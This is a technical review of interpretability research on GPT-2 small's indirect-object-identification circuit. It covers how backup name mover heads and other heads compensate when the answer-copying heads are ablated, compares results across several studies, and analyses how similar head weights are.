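Removing a head can change many predictions, and matter a great deal on particular texts, yet barely change average performance if the gains and losses nearly cancel. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the effects of heads in GPT-2 small on individual predictions in OpenWebText, a large sample of web pages. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. L8H10 and L9H5 have a harmful direct effect on more than half, yet they help on average.

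Which heads seem removable also depends on the text used to measure performance. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, the removable heads differed depending on whether the pruning was meant to preserve performance on Wikipedia text or on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Removing either set made the models reproduce less of their training text word for word, so the heads were clearly doing something that the performance scores didn't measure. Someone who wants a model to stop reciting its training data may welcome this effect.

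Michel and colleagues found more agreement across texts. When they removed single heads and measured the effects on two test sets for the same task, the effects had a correlation above 0.5, and the most important heads on one set tended to be the most important on the other. Perhaps the choice of test has little effect on which heads are essential but changes which of the others can be removed.

Some of the heads that appear to be spare capacity in pruning curves are inactive. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* finds that this is true of more than 12% of heads in the models it tested. Other heads appear to be spare because later heads make up for their loss, as *The Hydra Effect* describes.

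Removing heads that work together can destroy one ability almost entirely. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) groups heads into communities by how well the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. One community contains all five known induction heads and two of the three name mover heads from the Mary-and-John task. Ablating this community eliminated 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. This is compatible with the pruning results, because the community was chosen for its connections, whereas a pruning search avoids heads whose joint removal raises perplexity. But a search can only avoid damage that shows up on its test text, and damage to copying would barely show up on text with little repetition.

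## What happens when the heads that copy the answer are removed?

When all three heads that mainly copy the answer in the Mary-and-John task are removed, GPT-2 small still scores the right name above the wrong one by almost the same margin. Wang and colleagues found this while checking whether they had overlooked any heads that do the same job. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with different methods and agree that the loss is small, but they disagree about which heads make up for the missing ones.

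### The task and the circuit

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" is the subject of the second clause and the missing word, "Mary", is its indirect object. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with places, objects, and names from a list of 100 English first names. Each template has two versions, so the right name comes first in some sentences and second in others.

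One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit does roughly this with 26 heads of seven kinds.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Word after the first "John" | Record that the previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
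| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and write similar information |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Last token | Read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
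| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Last token | Support "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads, with help from the previous-token heads, attend to the word after the first "John", "went". Both kinds of head write information about where the first "John" is. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. They carry the information about the first "John" to the last token, so the name movers attend mainly to "Mary".

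The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about which name to avoid. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. For example, swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause reverses the position signal but doesn't change which name is repeated.

| Signals from the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference |
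|---|---|
| Both original | 3.55 |
| Position original, name random | 2.45 |
| Position original, name reversed | 1.77 |
| Position reversed, name original | −0.99 |
| Both reversed | −3.16 |

The position signal matters more than the name signal. Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", and reversing both makes it prefer "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% as large a drop as patching the S-inhibition heads.

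Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would make the model choose the wrong name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence was about John, this happened in only 0.4% of cases.

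### Finding the name movers

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, starting with each head's direct effect on the logits at the last token. They measured this effect by path patching, replacing the head's output with the one it produced when the sentence contained three unrelated names instead. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it.

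Patching a head can lower the logit difference even if the head doesn't copy anything, so copying was tested separately. On the task sentences, the three heads that supported the right name gave it an average attention weight of 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

The other test bypasses attention. It takes the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and passes it through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, as if the head were attending only to that name. The copy score is how often the name then has one of the five highest logits. All three heads scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. The two opposing heads scored 98% after Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of their OV matrices, which means that they find names in the same way but lower the names' logits.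 Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Later work supports these descriptions. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for reproducing such experiments, reports that L9H9 gives the right name an attention weight of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for L9H6 and 0.46 for L10H0, and that the heads copy in 96 to 100% of cases. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads by their weights alone and labels all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. *MURANO* notes that such tests show what a head tends to do, but don't show that it copied the answer on a particular sentence.

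### Removing all three

Each class in the circuit has several heads that behave similarly, so Wang and colleagues suspected that there might be more name movers than the three they had found. They mean-ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

When path patching was repeated with the answer-copying heads removed, different heads had the largest direct effects. Heads that had contributed only slightly to the right name now contributed the most. Both negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, L10H7, now helped. Some S-inhibition heads also contributed directly to the right name. Eight heads that did not already belong to another class had an effect above 2%, and these were classed as backup name movers. According to the paper, the cut-off was arbitrary and the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

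In the intact model, these eight heads do quite different things:

- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave like weaker name movers, attending to "Mary" and copying it.
- L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, so their effects on the logit difference largely cancel.
- L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it, which pushes towards the wrong answer.
- L9H7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying the name, but an appendix says that it writes negatively, which would lower the logit of "John" and so help.

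Only half of the group, then, are weaker versions of the heads they back up.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether every head in the circuit is needed. They ran the circuit alone and removed its heads one after another, which shows the loss step by step.

| Head removed next | Logit difference of the circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 | |
| L9H9 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| L10H0 | 1.91 | −0.35 |
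| L9H6 | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| L10H10 | 1.88 | −0.23 |
| L10H6 | 1.65 | −0.23 |
| L10H2 | 1.49 | −0.16 |
| L10H1 | 1.37 | −0.12 |
| L11H2 | 0.95 | −0.42 |
| L9H7 | 0.81 | −0.14 |

Removing the three name movers lowers performance by 0.51 in total, and then removing the six backups lowers it by another 1.30. Oddly, the largest single drop comes from removing L11H2, which normally copies the wrong name, and removing L9H6 after the other two name movers improves performance. The order of removal affects these figures because the backups are removed last, when the circuit has the fewest alternatives.

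Removing the name movers reduces the isolated circuit's logit difference by 19%, well above 5%. One possible reason is that heads outside the circuit also help make up the loss in the full model, but can't do so in the isolated circuit because their outputs are fixed at averages.

### How much the backups supply

Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout in 2026 with zero ablation. They used a single template in which the right name always comes first, and tested it on four samples of 96 sentences. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or by 11%. They also added up what each group of heads writes directly towards the right name and away from the wrong one:

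| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| All heads | +2.31 | +2.07 | −0.24 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

MLPs and embeddings account for the difference between the last two rows.

The backups roughly triple their contribution, but the combined contribution of the other 133 heads shifts by just as much, from slightly favouring the wrong name in the intact model to slightly favouring the right one after the knockout. So the figures from Gong and colleagues, who mostly credit the eight backups with the recovery, show that the backups provide only about half of it. Much of the remaining half probably comes from the two negative name movers, which are among the other heads and stop pushing against the right name after the knockout.

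Removing heads in groups shows how far the name movers and the backups can replace each other:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate damages | Damage when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The model still works when either group is removed, but removing both does 1.9 times the damage expected from removing the eleven heads separately. Treating each group as a single unit gives a cross-interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. With both groups removed, about half of the original logit difference remains, and the model still ranks the right name higher in 71% of cases, so the eleven heads are not the only route from "Mary" to the output.

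Gong and colleagues used their freezing test to see how far the backups respond to the loss. With the name movers removed, freezing the backups' outputs at the last token cost a further 0.57. Combining this result with the group ablations gives a rough breakdown of what the backups contribute once the name movers are gone:

| State of the 8 backups, with the name movers removed | Logit difference |
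|---|---|
| Free to respond | 2.29 |
| Frozen at their intact outputs | 1.72 |
| Removed | 1.27 |

After the heads that copy the answer are removed, the backup heads contribute 1.02 in total. About 0.57 of that comes from changes in what they write, and 0.45 comes from what they were already writing. As a group, the backups were therefore partly dormant before the removal and partly working in parallel with the removed heads.

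The backups' direct contribution rises by 1.11, about twice the loss from freezing them. Two effects may explain the difference. After the freeze, later heads can respond again and make up some of the loss. The final layer norm also rescales every head's contribution when the name movers' large outputs disappear, even if the backups' outputs are frozen.

For comparison, freezing eight randomly chosen heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some random sets probably did as much damage as the backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method caused a drop of 1.36, even though none of them were backups, so important responses must occur outside the eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues also name two heads, L11H1 and L11H6, that look like backups but were not on the original list.

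The backups' outputs grow gradually as the name movers are weakened. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average size of the backups' outputs rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and finally 15%. L10H6, a typical backup, attends to the right name with a weight of 0.29 in the intact model, and its direct contribution rises from +0.07 to +0.21 when the name movers are removed.

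### Which backups respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the backup heads one at a time, using 1,000 sentence pairs. They replaced each head's output with its output on the same template filled with three unrelated names. They recorded each head's total effect in the intact model and its cross-interaction with the three name movers as a group. The figures for the damaged model in this table are the sum of those two values.

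| Backup head | Total effect, intact model | Total effect, name movers ablated | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H1 | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H7 | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| L11H9 | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| L10H6 | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |

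They conclude that there are two kinds of backup. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have about the same effect with or without the name movers, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02 in either direction. When the name movers are removed, L10H2 matters six times as much, and L11H2 goes from harming the right answer to helping it. L10H6 and L11H9 change in the same direction by smaller amounts.

Most of the heads that closely resemble name movers therefore don't respond to the removal. Of the four heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it, only L10H6 has a clear positive cross-interaction. The two largest responses come from L10H2, which normally copies both names, and L11H2, which normally copies the wrong name. A researcher who looked for backups by searching for weak name movers would miss the two heads that change most.

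L11H2 would also be easy to miss if heads were tested only in pairs. Its cross-interaction is only +0.008 with L9H9, the strongest name mover, but +0.596 with the three name movers together. Removing L9H9 alone evidently leaves enough of the normal signal for L11H2 to behave as usual. L10H2, by contrast, has a cross-interaction of +0.146 with L9H9 alone.

The largest change is in the negative name mover L10H7, which nobody classes as a backup. Ablating L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 when the name movers are also ablated. This change of about 1.5 is larger than the sum of the eight backups' cross-interactions (1.06). It agrees with what Wang and colleagues saw after their knockout and fits the large shift that Gong and colleagues found among the other 133 heads.

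The same measurements show how misleading single-head ablation is for the name movers themselves. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues denoised a single name mover, the model moved strongly towards the right answer, but noising the same head did little damage:

| Name mover | Gain from denoising | Damage from noising |
|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | 2.58 | 0.29 |
| L9H6 | 1.09 | −0.47 |
| L10H0 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

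Removing L9H9 barely affects the model's performance, even though the head provides enough information to determine the answer. More surprisingly, removing L9H6 improves performance. Perhaps L10H7, which lowers the answer's score, then weakens by more than L9H6 had contributed. Wang and colleagues found that removing L9H6 also improved the isolated circuit, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of one method.

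### Where the measurements disagree

The studies disagree mainly about whether removing the name movers lowers the logit difference at all. Wang and colleagues found a drop of 5% and Gong and colleagues one of 11%, but when *MURANO* replaced the outputs of the three name movers with averages, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.52. All three results show that the model can prefer the right name without these heads. Gong and colleagues probably found the largest drop at least partly because they used zero ablation, which tends to do extra damage.

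The choice of sentences probably matters too. In the single template that Gong and colleagues used, the right name always comes first, so a head that always attends to the first name looks as if it were picking out the right one. Both Wang and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order of the names. The intact model's logit difference was also lower in the single-template experiment (2.57, compared with 3.56 in the original study), so the same absolute drop is a larger percentage.

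The apparent conflict over the backup heads comes mostly from what the researchers measured. Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads by their direct effects after the knockout, and Gong and colleagues report direct contributions for the group as a whole. Neither result implies that every head in the group changed. The increase in the total could come largely from L10H2, L11H2 and L10H6, as the head-by-head figures roughly suggest.

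A head's direct effect can also rise while its total effect stays the same. Suppose L10H10 writes 0.1 towards "Mary" in the intact model and 0.3 after the knockout, but a negative name mover in layer 11 subtracts 0.2 in response. Ablating L10H10 would then reduce the signal for "Mary" by 0.1 in both cases, and its cross-interaction with the name movers would be zero even though its output had tripled. These numbers are made up, but L11H10 could respond this way. So an unchanged total effect is good evidence that the model relies on a head no more than before, but weaker evidence that the head did not respond. Freezing L10H10 and L10H1 individually would help show whether they responded.

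The conflict over L9H6 is harder to explain. *MURANO* reports that replacing the output of a name mover, including L9H6, with its output from a corrupted prompt does more damage than doing the same to any other head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that replacing L9H6 helps. The two results are compatible if the swap in *MURANO* captured only direct effects, because L9H6 does write towards the right name. They contradict each other if the outputs of later heads could change in response to the swap.

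### Which heads are dormant and which work in parallel

Removing the name movers can't change the outputs of two of the eight backups, L9H0 and L9H7. Both are in layer 9, alongside the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and before the third, L10H0, so they can't read anything the name movers write. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which tests the circuit by altering L9H6 and L9H9 in graded steps, leaves out L9H0 and L9H7 for this reason. The two heads are active, however. If their direct effects were larger after the knockout, the MLPs or the final layer norm must have processed the same outputs differently.

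L10H10 and L10H1 could respond to the loss of the two name movers in layer 9, but they probably work in parallel with those heads as well. Their total effects hardly change. Their normal outputs already contain the answer, since copying them into a run on three unrelated names raises the logit difference by 0.48 for L10H10 and 0.26 for L10H1. A dormant head would add nothing in this test. Cross-interactions are close to zero, so these heads look more like the additive halves in the toy model than like a capped pair.

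L10H6 already supports the right name in the intact model, and both its direct contribution and its total effect increase after the knockout.

L10H2, L11H9 and L11H2 come closest to being dormant backups, because they support the right answer mainly after the name movers are removed. L10H2 is the clearest example, and L11H9 shows the same pattern on a much smaller scale. In the intact model, these two heads copy both names about equally, so each head's contributions to the two names cancel in the logit difference. A measure that tracked only the logit of "Mary" might not show them as dormant.

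L11H2 opposes the correct answer before the copying heads are removed and supports it afterward, so "dormant" describes it badly. It is in the last layer, where only an MLP and the final layer norm can alter its effect, so the reversal almost certainly reflects a change in what the head writes. L10H7 reverses similarly, and by more, even though it is usually labeled a negative name mover. In both cases, part of the apparent backup effect comes from the head no longer opposing the correct answer.

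## Are other information-moving jobs in GPT-2 also shared, and are the copies exact?

The name movers finish a job that four earlier groups of heads start, and each of these groups has at least two members. But losing one of these heads usually costs more than losing a name mover. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the damage in the same way as for the backup heads:

| Job | Damage from ablating each head alone |
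|---|---|
| Previous-token | L4H11: 0.45, L2H2: 0.06 |
| Duplicate-token | L3H0: 0.54, L0H1: 0.18, L0H10: 0.17 |
| Induction | L5H5: 1.08, L6H9: 0.44, L5H9: 0.38, L5H8: 0.11 |
| S-inhibition | L8H6: 1.21, L7H9: 0.99, L8H10: 0.96, L7H3: 0.51 |

Ablating L9H9, the strongest name mover, causes damage of 0.29, and nine of these 13 heads each cause more when ablated. If other heads can compensate for them, they recover only part of the loss.

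### Previous-token heads

To check that L2H2 and L4H11 do the same job outside the name task, Wang and colleagues gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. The two heads attended to the previous token more than any other heads did.

Heads vary in how strongly they attend to the previous token, though. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than any other relative position. L4H11 favors it far more than even the other strongest heads do, giving it roughly a hundred times as much attention as everything else combined, compared with only about twice as much for L3H3.

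The heads also find the previous token in different ways. L2H2 and L3H3 give higher scores to more recent tokens and a low score to any token that matches the current one. Since GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, the previous token gets the highest score. L4H11 instead picks out the previous token directly, using information that earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. Blurring the position information so that ten neighbouring positions look alike ruins L2H2's attention pattern but barely changes L4H11's.

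So L4H11 is not a copy of L2H2, and it seems to depend partly on heads like L2H2. But ablating L2H2 does almost no damage, presumably because L1H0, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7 supply similar information. If so, the redundancy is among the early heads that feed L4H11. Ablating L2H2 and the other five together would test this.

L4H11 itself has considerable influence. In one text, GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a 99% probability of coming next, because the same word had followed "ninja" earlier. Redirecting L4H11's attention so that "pirate" seemed to follow "ninja", and doubling the head's output, raised the probability of "pirate" to 65% and lowered that of "turtle" to 26%. The doubling probably exaggerates the effect.

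### Duplicate-token heads

On the repeated random sequences, L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier occurrence of the current token. L0H10 did not stand out. Wang and colleagues found that on ordinary text, L0H10 attends strongly to the current token, and attends to the earlier occurrence when the token is a repeated name.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated the count and replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which had the highest duplicate-token score of any head. That makes three candidates in the first layer, and they differ in how far back they look:

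- L0H1 attends mostly to nearby repeats, and its attention falls off roughly exponentially with distance.
- L0H10 also favours nearby repeats, but gives them only about a quarter of its attention.
- L0H5 attends almost evenly to all earlier occurrences, near or far. It behaves differently on very common tokens such as commas and "and".

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the two occurrences of "John" are six tokens apart, so L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 can all find the repetition. If the name had last appeared several paragraphs earlier, probably only L0H5 would find it. These heads look interchangeable in the name task partly because its sentences are short.

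### Induction heads

Wang and colleagues tested the induction heads on the repeated random sequences, where the model can't guess the next token from its meaning. They checked whether the heads attend to the right token and raise its logit. L5H5 and L6H9 did both, ranking among the five heads with the strongest attention of this kind and among the 20 that contributed most to the right prediction.

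L5H8 and L5H9 are less clear examples of induction heads. In the name task, L5H8 gives the word after the first "John" less than 0.1 of its attention, though only the start token gets more. L5H9 attends to that word but also to tokens before the name. Yamagiwa and colleagues found six induction heads, more than the original study had listed.

Heads with other labels also take part in this kind of copying. On repeated random sequences, most of the name movers and their backups raise the model's score for the correct token, while the negative name movers lower it.

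In the name task, the induction heads indicate a position instead of predicting the next word. L5H5 matters most among them, and ablating it alone does more damage than ablating any other head in the model except L8H6.

That ranking depends on how the prompt is corrupted. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted sentences in which the two names had changed places, none of the four induction heads ranked among the 26 most important heads. This is probably because the repeated name is in the same position in both sentences, so a head that indicates position writes much the same output for each. A researcher who used only this test would conclude that the induction heads are dispensable.

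Induction heads also affect text outside the name task. In small informal tests, ablating the strongest ones together made GPT-2 small's generated text more repetitive, while ablating just one usually made little difference. The effect was largest with about four heads ablated and shrank when more were ablated. This suggests that induction heads can partly substitute for one another in ordinary text, but the evidence is weak because repetition is an indirect measure of what these heads do.

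### S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues identified the four S-inhibition heads by patching the paths into the name movers' queries. The effects of the position signal and the name signal that these heads send roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{name}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{name}}$ works the same way, and is 0 if the name is random. The formula is off by an average of 7% of the normal logit difference.

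The position signal the heads use seems to be relative rather than based on the absolute position of the first "John" in the text. Adding text before both occurrences of "John" left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 instead of 3.56.

All four heads do substantial damage when ablated alone, so they may work like the additive halves in the toy model.

### Removing whole groups

Removing a whole group of heads helps show whether their effects overlap or add up. In the isolated circuit, which scores 2.62 when intact, Wang and colleagues also removed each of these groups and then put single heads back.

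| Group | Whole group removed | One head put back | Sum of separate gains | Gain from the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 1.31 | L4H11: 2.28, L2H2: 1.75 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.60 | L0H1: 1.90, L0H10: 1.66, L3H0: 1.05 | 2.81 | 2.02 |
| Induction | 0.97 | L5H5: 2.12, L6H9: 1.46 | 1.64 (two heads) | 1.65 |
| S-inhibition | 0.24 | L8H10: 1.01, L7H9: 0.92, L8H6: 0.86, L7H3: 0.43 | 2.26 | 2.38 |

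The separate gains from the heads in a group should sum to the gain from the whole group if their effects are additive, and to more than that if the heads overlap, because each overlapping head contributes more when it is the only one left. By this measure, the duplicate-token heads clearly overlap, while the previous-token and S-inhibition heads are close to additive. L5H5 and L6H9 are also close to additive, and together they account for nearly the whole gain from the induction heads.

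These sums are sensitive to the intact circuit's score, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its main text says the circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference, which would be 3.10. With that score, the gain from each whole group would be 0.48 larger. The duplicate-token heads would still overlap (2.81 compared with 2.50), but the heads in the other groups would seem to depend on each other more than they replace each other.

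The results for L3H0 also differ between the full model and the isolated circuit. Of the duplicate-token heads, it matters most in the full model but restores the least in the isolated circuit. Perhaps L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 can substitute for one another in the full model, so losing one has little effect, while L3H0 has no close substitute. L0H5 can't do this in the isolated circuit, which doesn't include it.

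### Two routes to the same position

The duplicate-token heads and the induction heads could be redundant as groups, because both pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. The only difference is that the induction heads need the previous-token heads to locate it, while the duplicate-token heads locate it directly.

Both groups mostly pass on information about position. When Wang and colleagues replaced the groups' outputs with those from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same place, the logit difference fell by less than 8% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. In principle, then, either group could supply what the later heads need if the other failed.

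The group ablations suggest that neither route is enough on its own, at least in the isolated circuit. Removing the duplicate-token heads cuts the logit difference from 2.62 to 0.60, and removing the induction heads cuts it to 0.97. If either route were enough, the difference would stay near 2.62. The two drops, 2.02 and 1.65, add up to 3.67, which is more than the circuit's whole logit difference. For the cross-interaction to be positive, the circuit would have to favour "John" by more than 1.05 with both groups removed, but a circuit that can't detect the repetition should be roughly neutral between the names. The two routes therefore look complementary, and using 3.10 as the baseline strengthens the case.

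However, the averages that replace the removed heads' outputs come from sentences with no repeated name, so ablating the duplicate-token heads may insert a signal that nothing has been repeated. That would conflict with the signal from the induction heads, which might compensate better without this misleading signal. A fairer test would ablate each group separately and then both together in the full model, using more than one kind of replacement.

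### Dependence between successive steps

Most of the measured interactions among these groups are cases of dependence. The clearest examples are the 36 negative cross-interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between the S-inhibition heads and the nine earlier heads. None of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero:

| Earlier head | with L7H3 | with L7H9 | with L8H6 | with L8H10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
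| L0H1 | −0.012 | −0.049 | −0.050 | −0.036 |
| L0H10 | −0.043 | −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.027 |
| L3H0 | −0.064 | −0.099 | −0.167 | −0.116 |
| L2H2 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.013 |
| L4H11 | −0.037 | −0.127 | −0.252 | −0.079 |
| L5H5 | −0.067 | −0.240 | −0.503 | −0.203 |
| L5H8 | −0.046 | −0.072 | −0.087 | −0.018 |
| L5H9 | −0.023 | −0.099 | −0.162 | −0.118 |
| L6H9 | −0.025 | −0.131 | −0.295 | −0.069 |

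L5H5 and L8H6 are the pair with the strongest interaction. Ablating L8H6 does damage of 1.21 in the intact model, but only 0.71 if L5H5 is already gone, because L8H6 then has less to pass on. For the same reason, the damage from ablating L5H5 falls from 1.08 to 0.58 once L8H6 is gone.

In the same table, L5H5's four interactions add up to −1.01, close in size to its total effect of 1.08. We would expect this if L5H5 affected the answer almost entirely through the S-inhibition heads, with each carrying a separate share. For most of the other earlier heads, the interactions also add up to nearly the size of the total effect. L5H8 is an exception, with interactions that add up to about twice its effect.

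Denoising gives further evidence of dependence. Copying L5H5's normal output into a run on three unrelated names raises the logit difference by only 0.02. The signal has little effect when the sentence doesn't contain the repetition it refers to.

Every pair in the table joins an earlier step to a later one. The results are strong evidence that the steps depend on each other, but they don't show whether two induction heads, or an induction head and a duplicate-token head, can replace one another.

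### How similar are the heads' weights?

Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts. They think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers test only a narrow slice of a model's training text. The first-layer duplicate-token heads fit this view well, since they differ mainly in how far back they attend.

Comparing weights avoids having to choose test sentences. Each of a head's query, key and value matrices reads from 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and its output matrix writes to 64 dimensions. The projection kernel, which Yamagiwa and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small, measures how far two of these 64-dimensional subspaces overlap:

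1. Find the two directions, one in each subspace, with the smallest angle $\theta_1$ between them.
2. Repeat this using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are 64 angles.
3. Add up the squared cosines.

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

Identical subspaces score 64 and perpendicular ones score 0. Two subspaces that share exactly 10 directions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10. Two random subspaces of this size would score about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even a modest overlap is well above chance.

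Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by their overlap and checked whether heads with the same job came out near the top. They compared queries with queries, keys with keys, values with values and outputs with outputs, and averaged the results. A pair with the same job outranked a pair without a shared job about 81% of the time (an ROC-AUC of 0.809, where 0.5 is chance). But pairs with the same job are very rare; for example, there are only 15 pairs of induction heads. The PR-AUC, which takes this rarity into account, was 0.047 out of a possible 1. That was higher than for the four other similarity measures they tried, but most of the highly ranked pairs still did not have the same job.

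Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that heads with the same job overlap heavily and handle similar information. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the heads are identical. If the heads in each group were exact copies, they would score 64 and dominate the top of the ranking.

A high score would not prove that two heads were copies, either. The kernel measures only which directions a head uses, not how strongly it uses them or what it does with them. Reversing the sign of a head's output matrix leaves its subspace unchanged, so a name mover and its exact opposite would get the maximum score.

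A low score also doesn't rule out a connection. Experiments show that the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, but the relevant weights overlap only slightly. The kernel does detect other known connections, such as those from L4H11 to the induction heads' keys and from L8H10 to L9H6's queries.

L4H7 also stood out in the kernel. Its value and output weights overlap with those of many other heads, but it attends almost entirely to its own position, so it moves hardly anything between tokens. The residual stream already carries information forward at each position, so it is unclear what L4H7 adds.

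### Copies in one direction only

Two heads may duplicate each other in a small part of what they write and differ in the rest. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such parts by splitting each head's OV matrix with the singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each term reads one direction ($v_i$) from the residual stream and writes one direction ($u_i$) to it, with strength $s_i$. They then measured how closely each term of the S-inhibition heads matched the QK matrix of name mover head L9H9.

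In each S-inhibition head, one or two of the 64 terms accounted for most of the match. L8H6's strongest term was five standard deviations above that head's average. To test whether these terms mattered, Merullo and colleagues deleted them one at a time and measured how much more L9H9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting a head's strongest term generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, but deleting L7H3's had little effect.

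They also replaced L8H10's whole output with a multiple of a single direction. A large multiple of one sign shifted L9H9's attention away from the first name, and a large multiple of the opposite sign shifted it away from the second. This happened whatever the names were, so the direction indicates a position.

A few such directions carry almost all of the signal. When Merullo and colleagues swapped only these directions between matched sentences, the logit difference fell by 97.5%, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases.

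With two names, the S-inhibition heads look like near-copies because each only has to point to the first or second name. Merullo and colleagues tested the heads with more options, using prompts that list several objects and then repeat all but one in a different order, so that the model has to supply the missing object. Changing L8H10's pointer alone could move L9H9's attention to the first or last object, but could not single out those in between. Combining the three strongest pointers, without L7H3's, made it possible to select any object in a short list. Each object had its own region in the three-dimensional space, and the regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

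Setting the three pointers by hand to the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The pointers can therefore do more together than any one of them can alone. A researcher who tested only two names would miss this and might call the heads redundant.

L3H0 passes information to the S-inhibition heads in a similar way, through two of its 64 terms. Adding L3H0's signal at either name, just before the S-inhibition heads act, changes which name L9H9 attends to less. Merullo and colleagues did not find a similarly small set of terms linking the previous-token heads to the induction heads. Only some jobs may involve passing information through just one or two directions.

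### One operation spread over several heads

The list results suggest another arrangement, which researchers call attention-head superposition: several heads carry out one operation together, and each of them also takes part in other operations. Suppose that two heads make these contributions to the logits:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Head 2 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
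| Sum | +2 | 0 | 0 |

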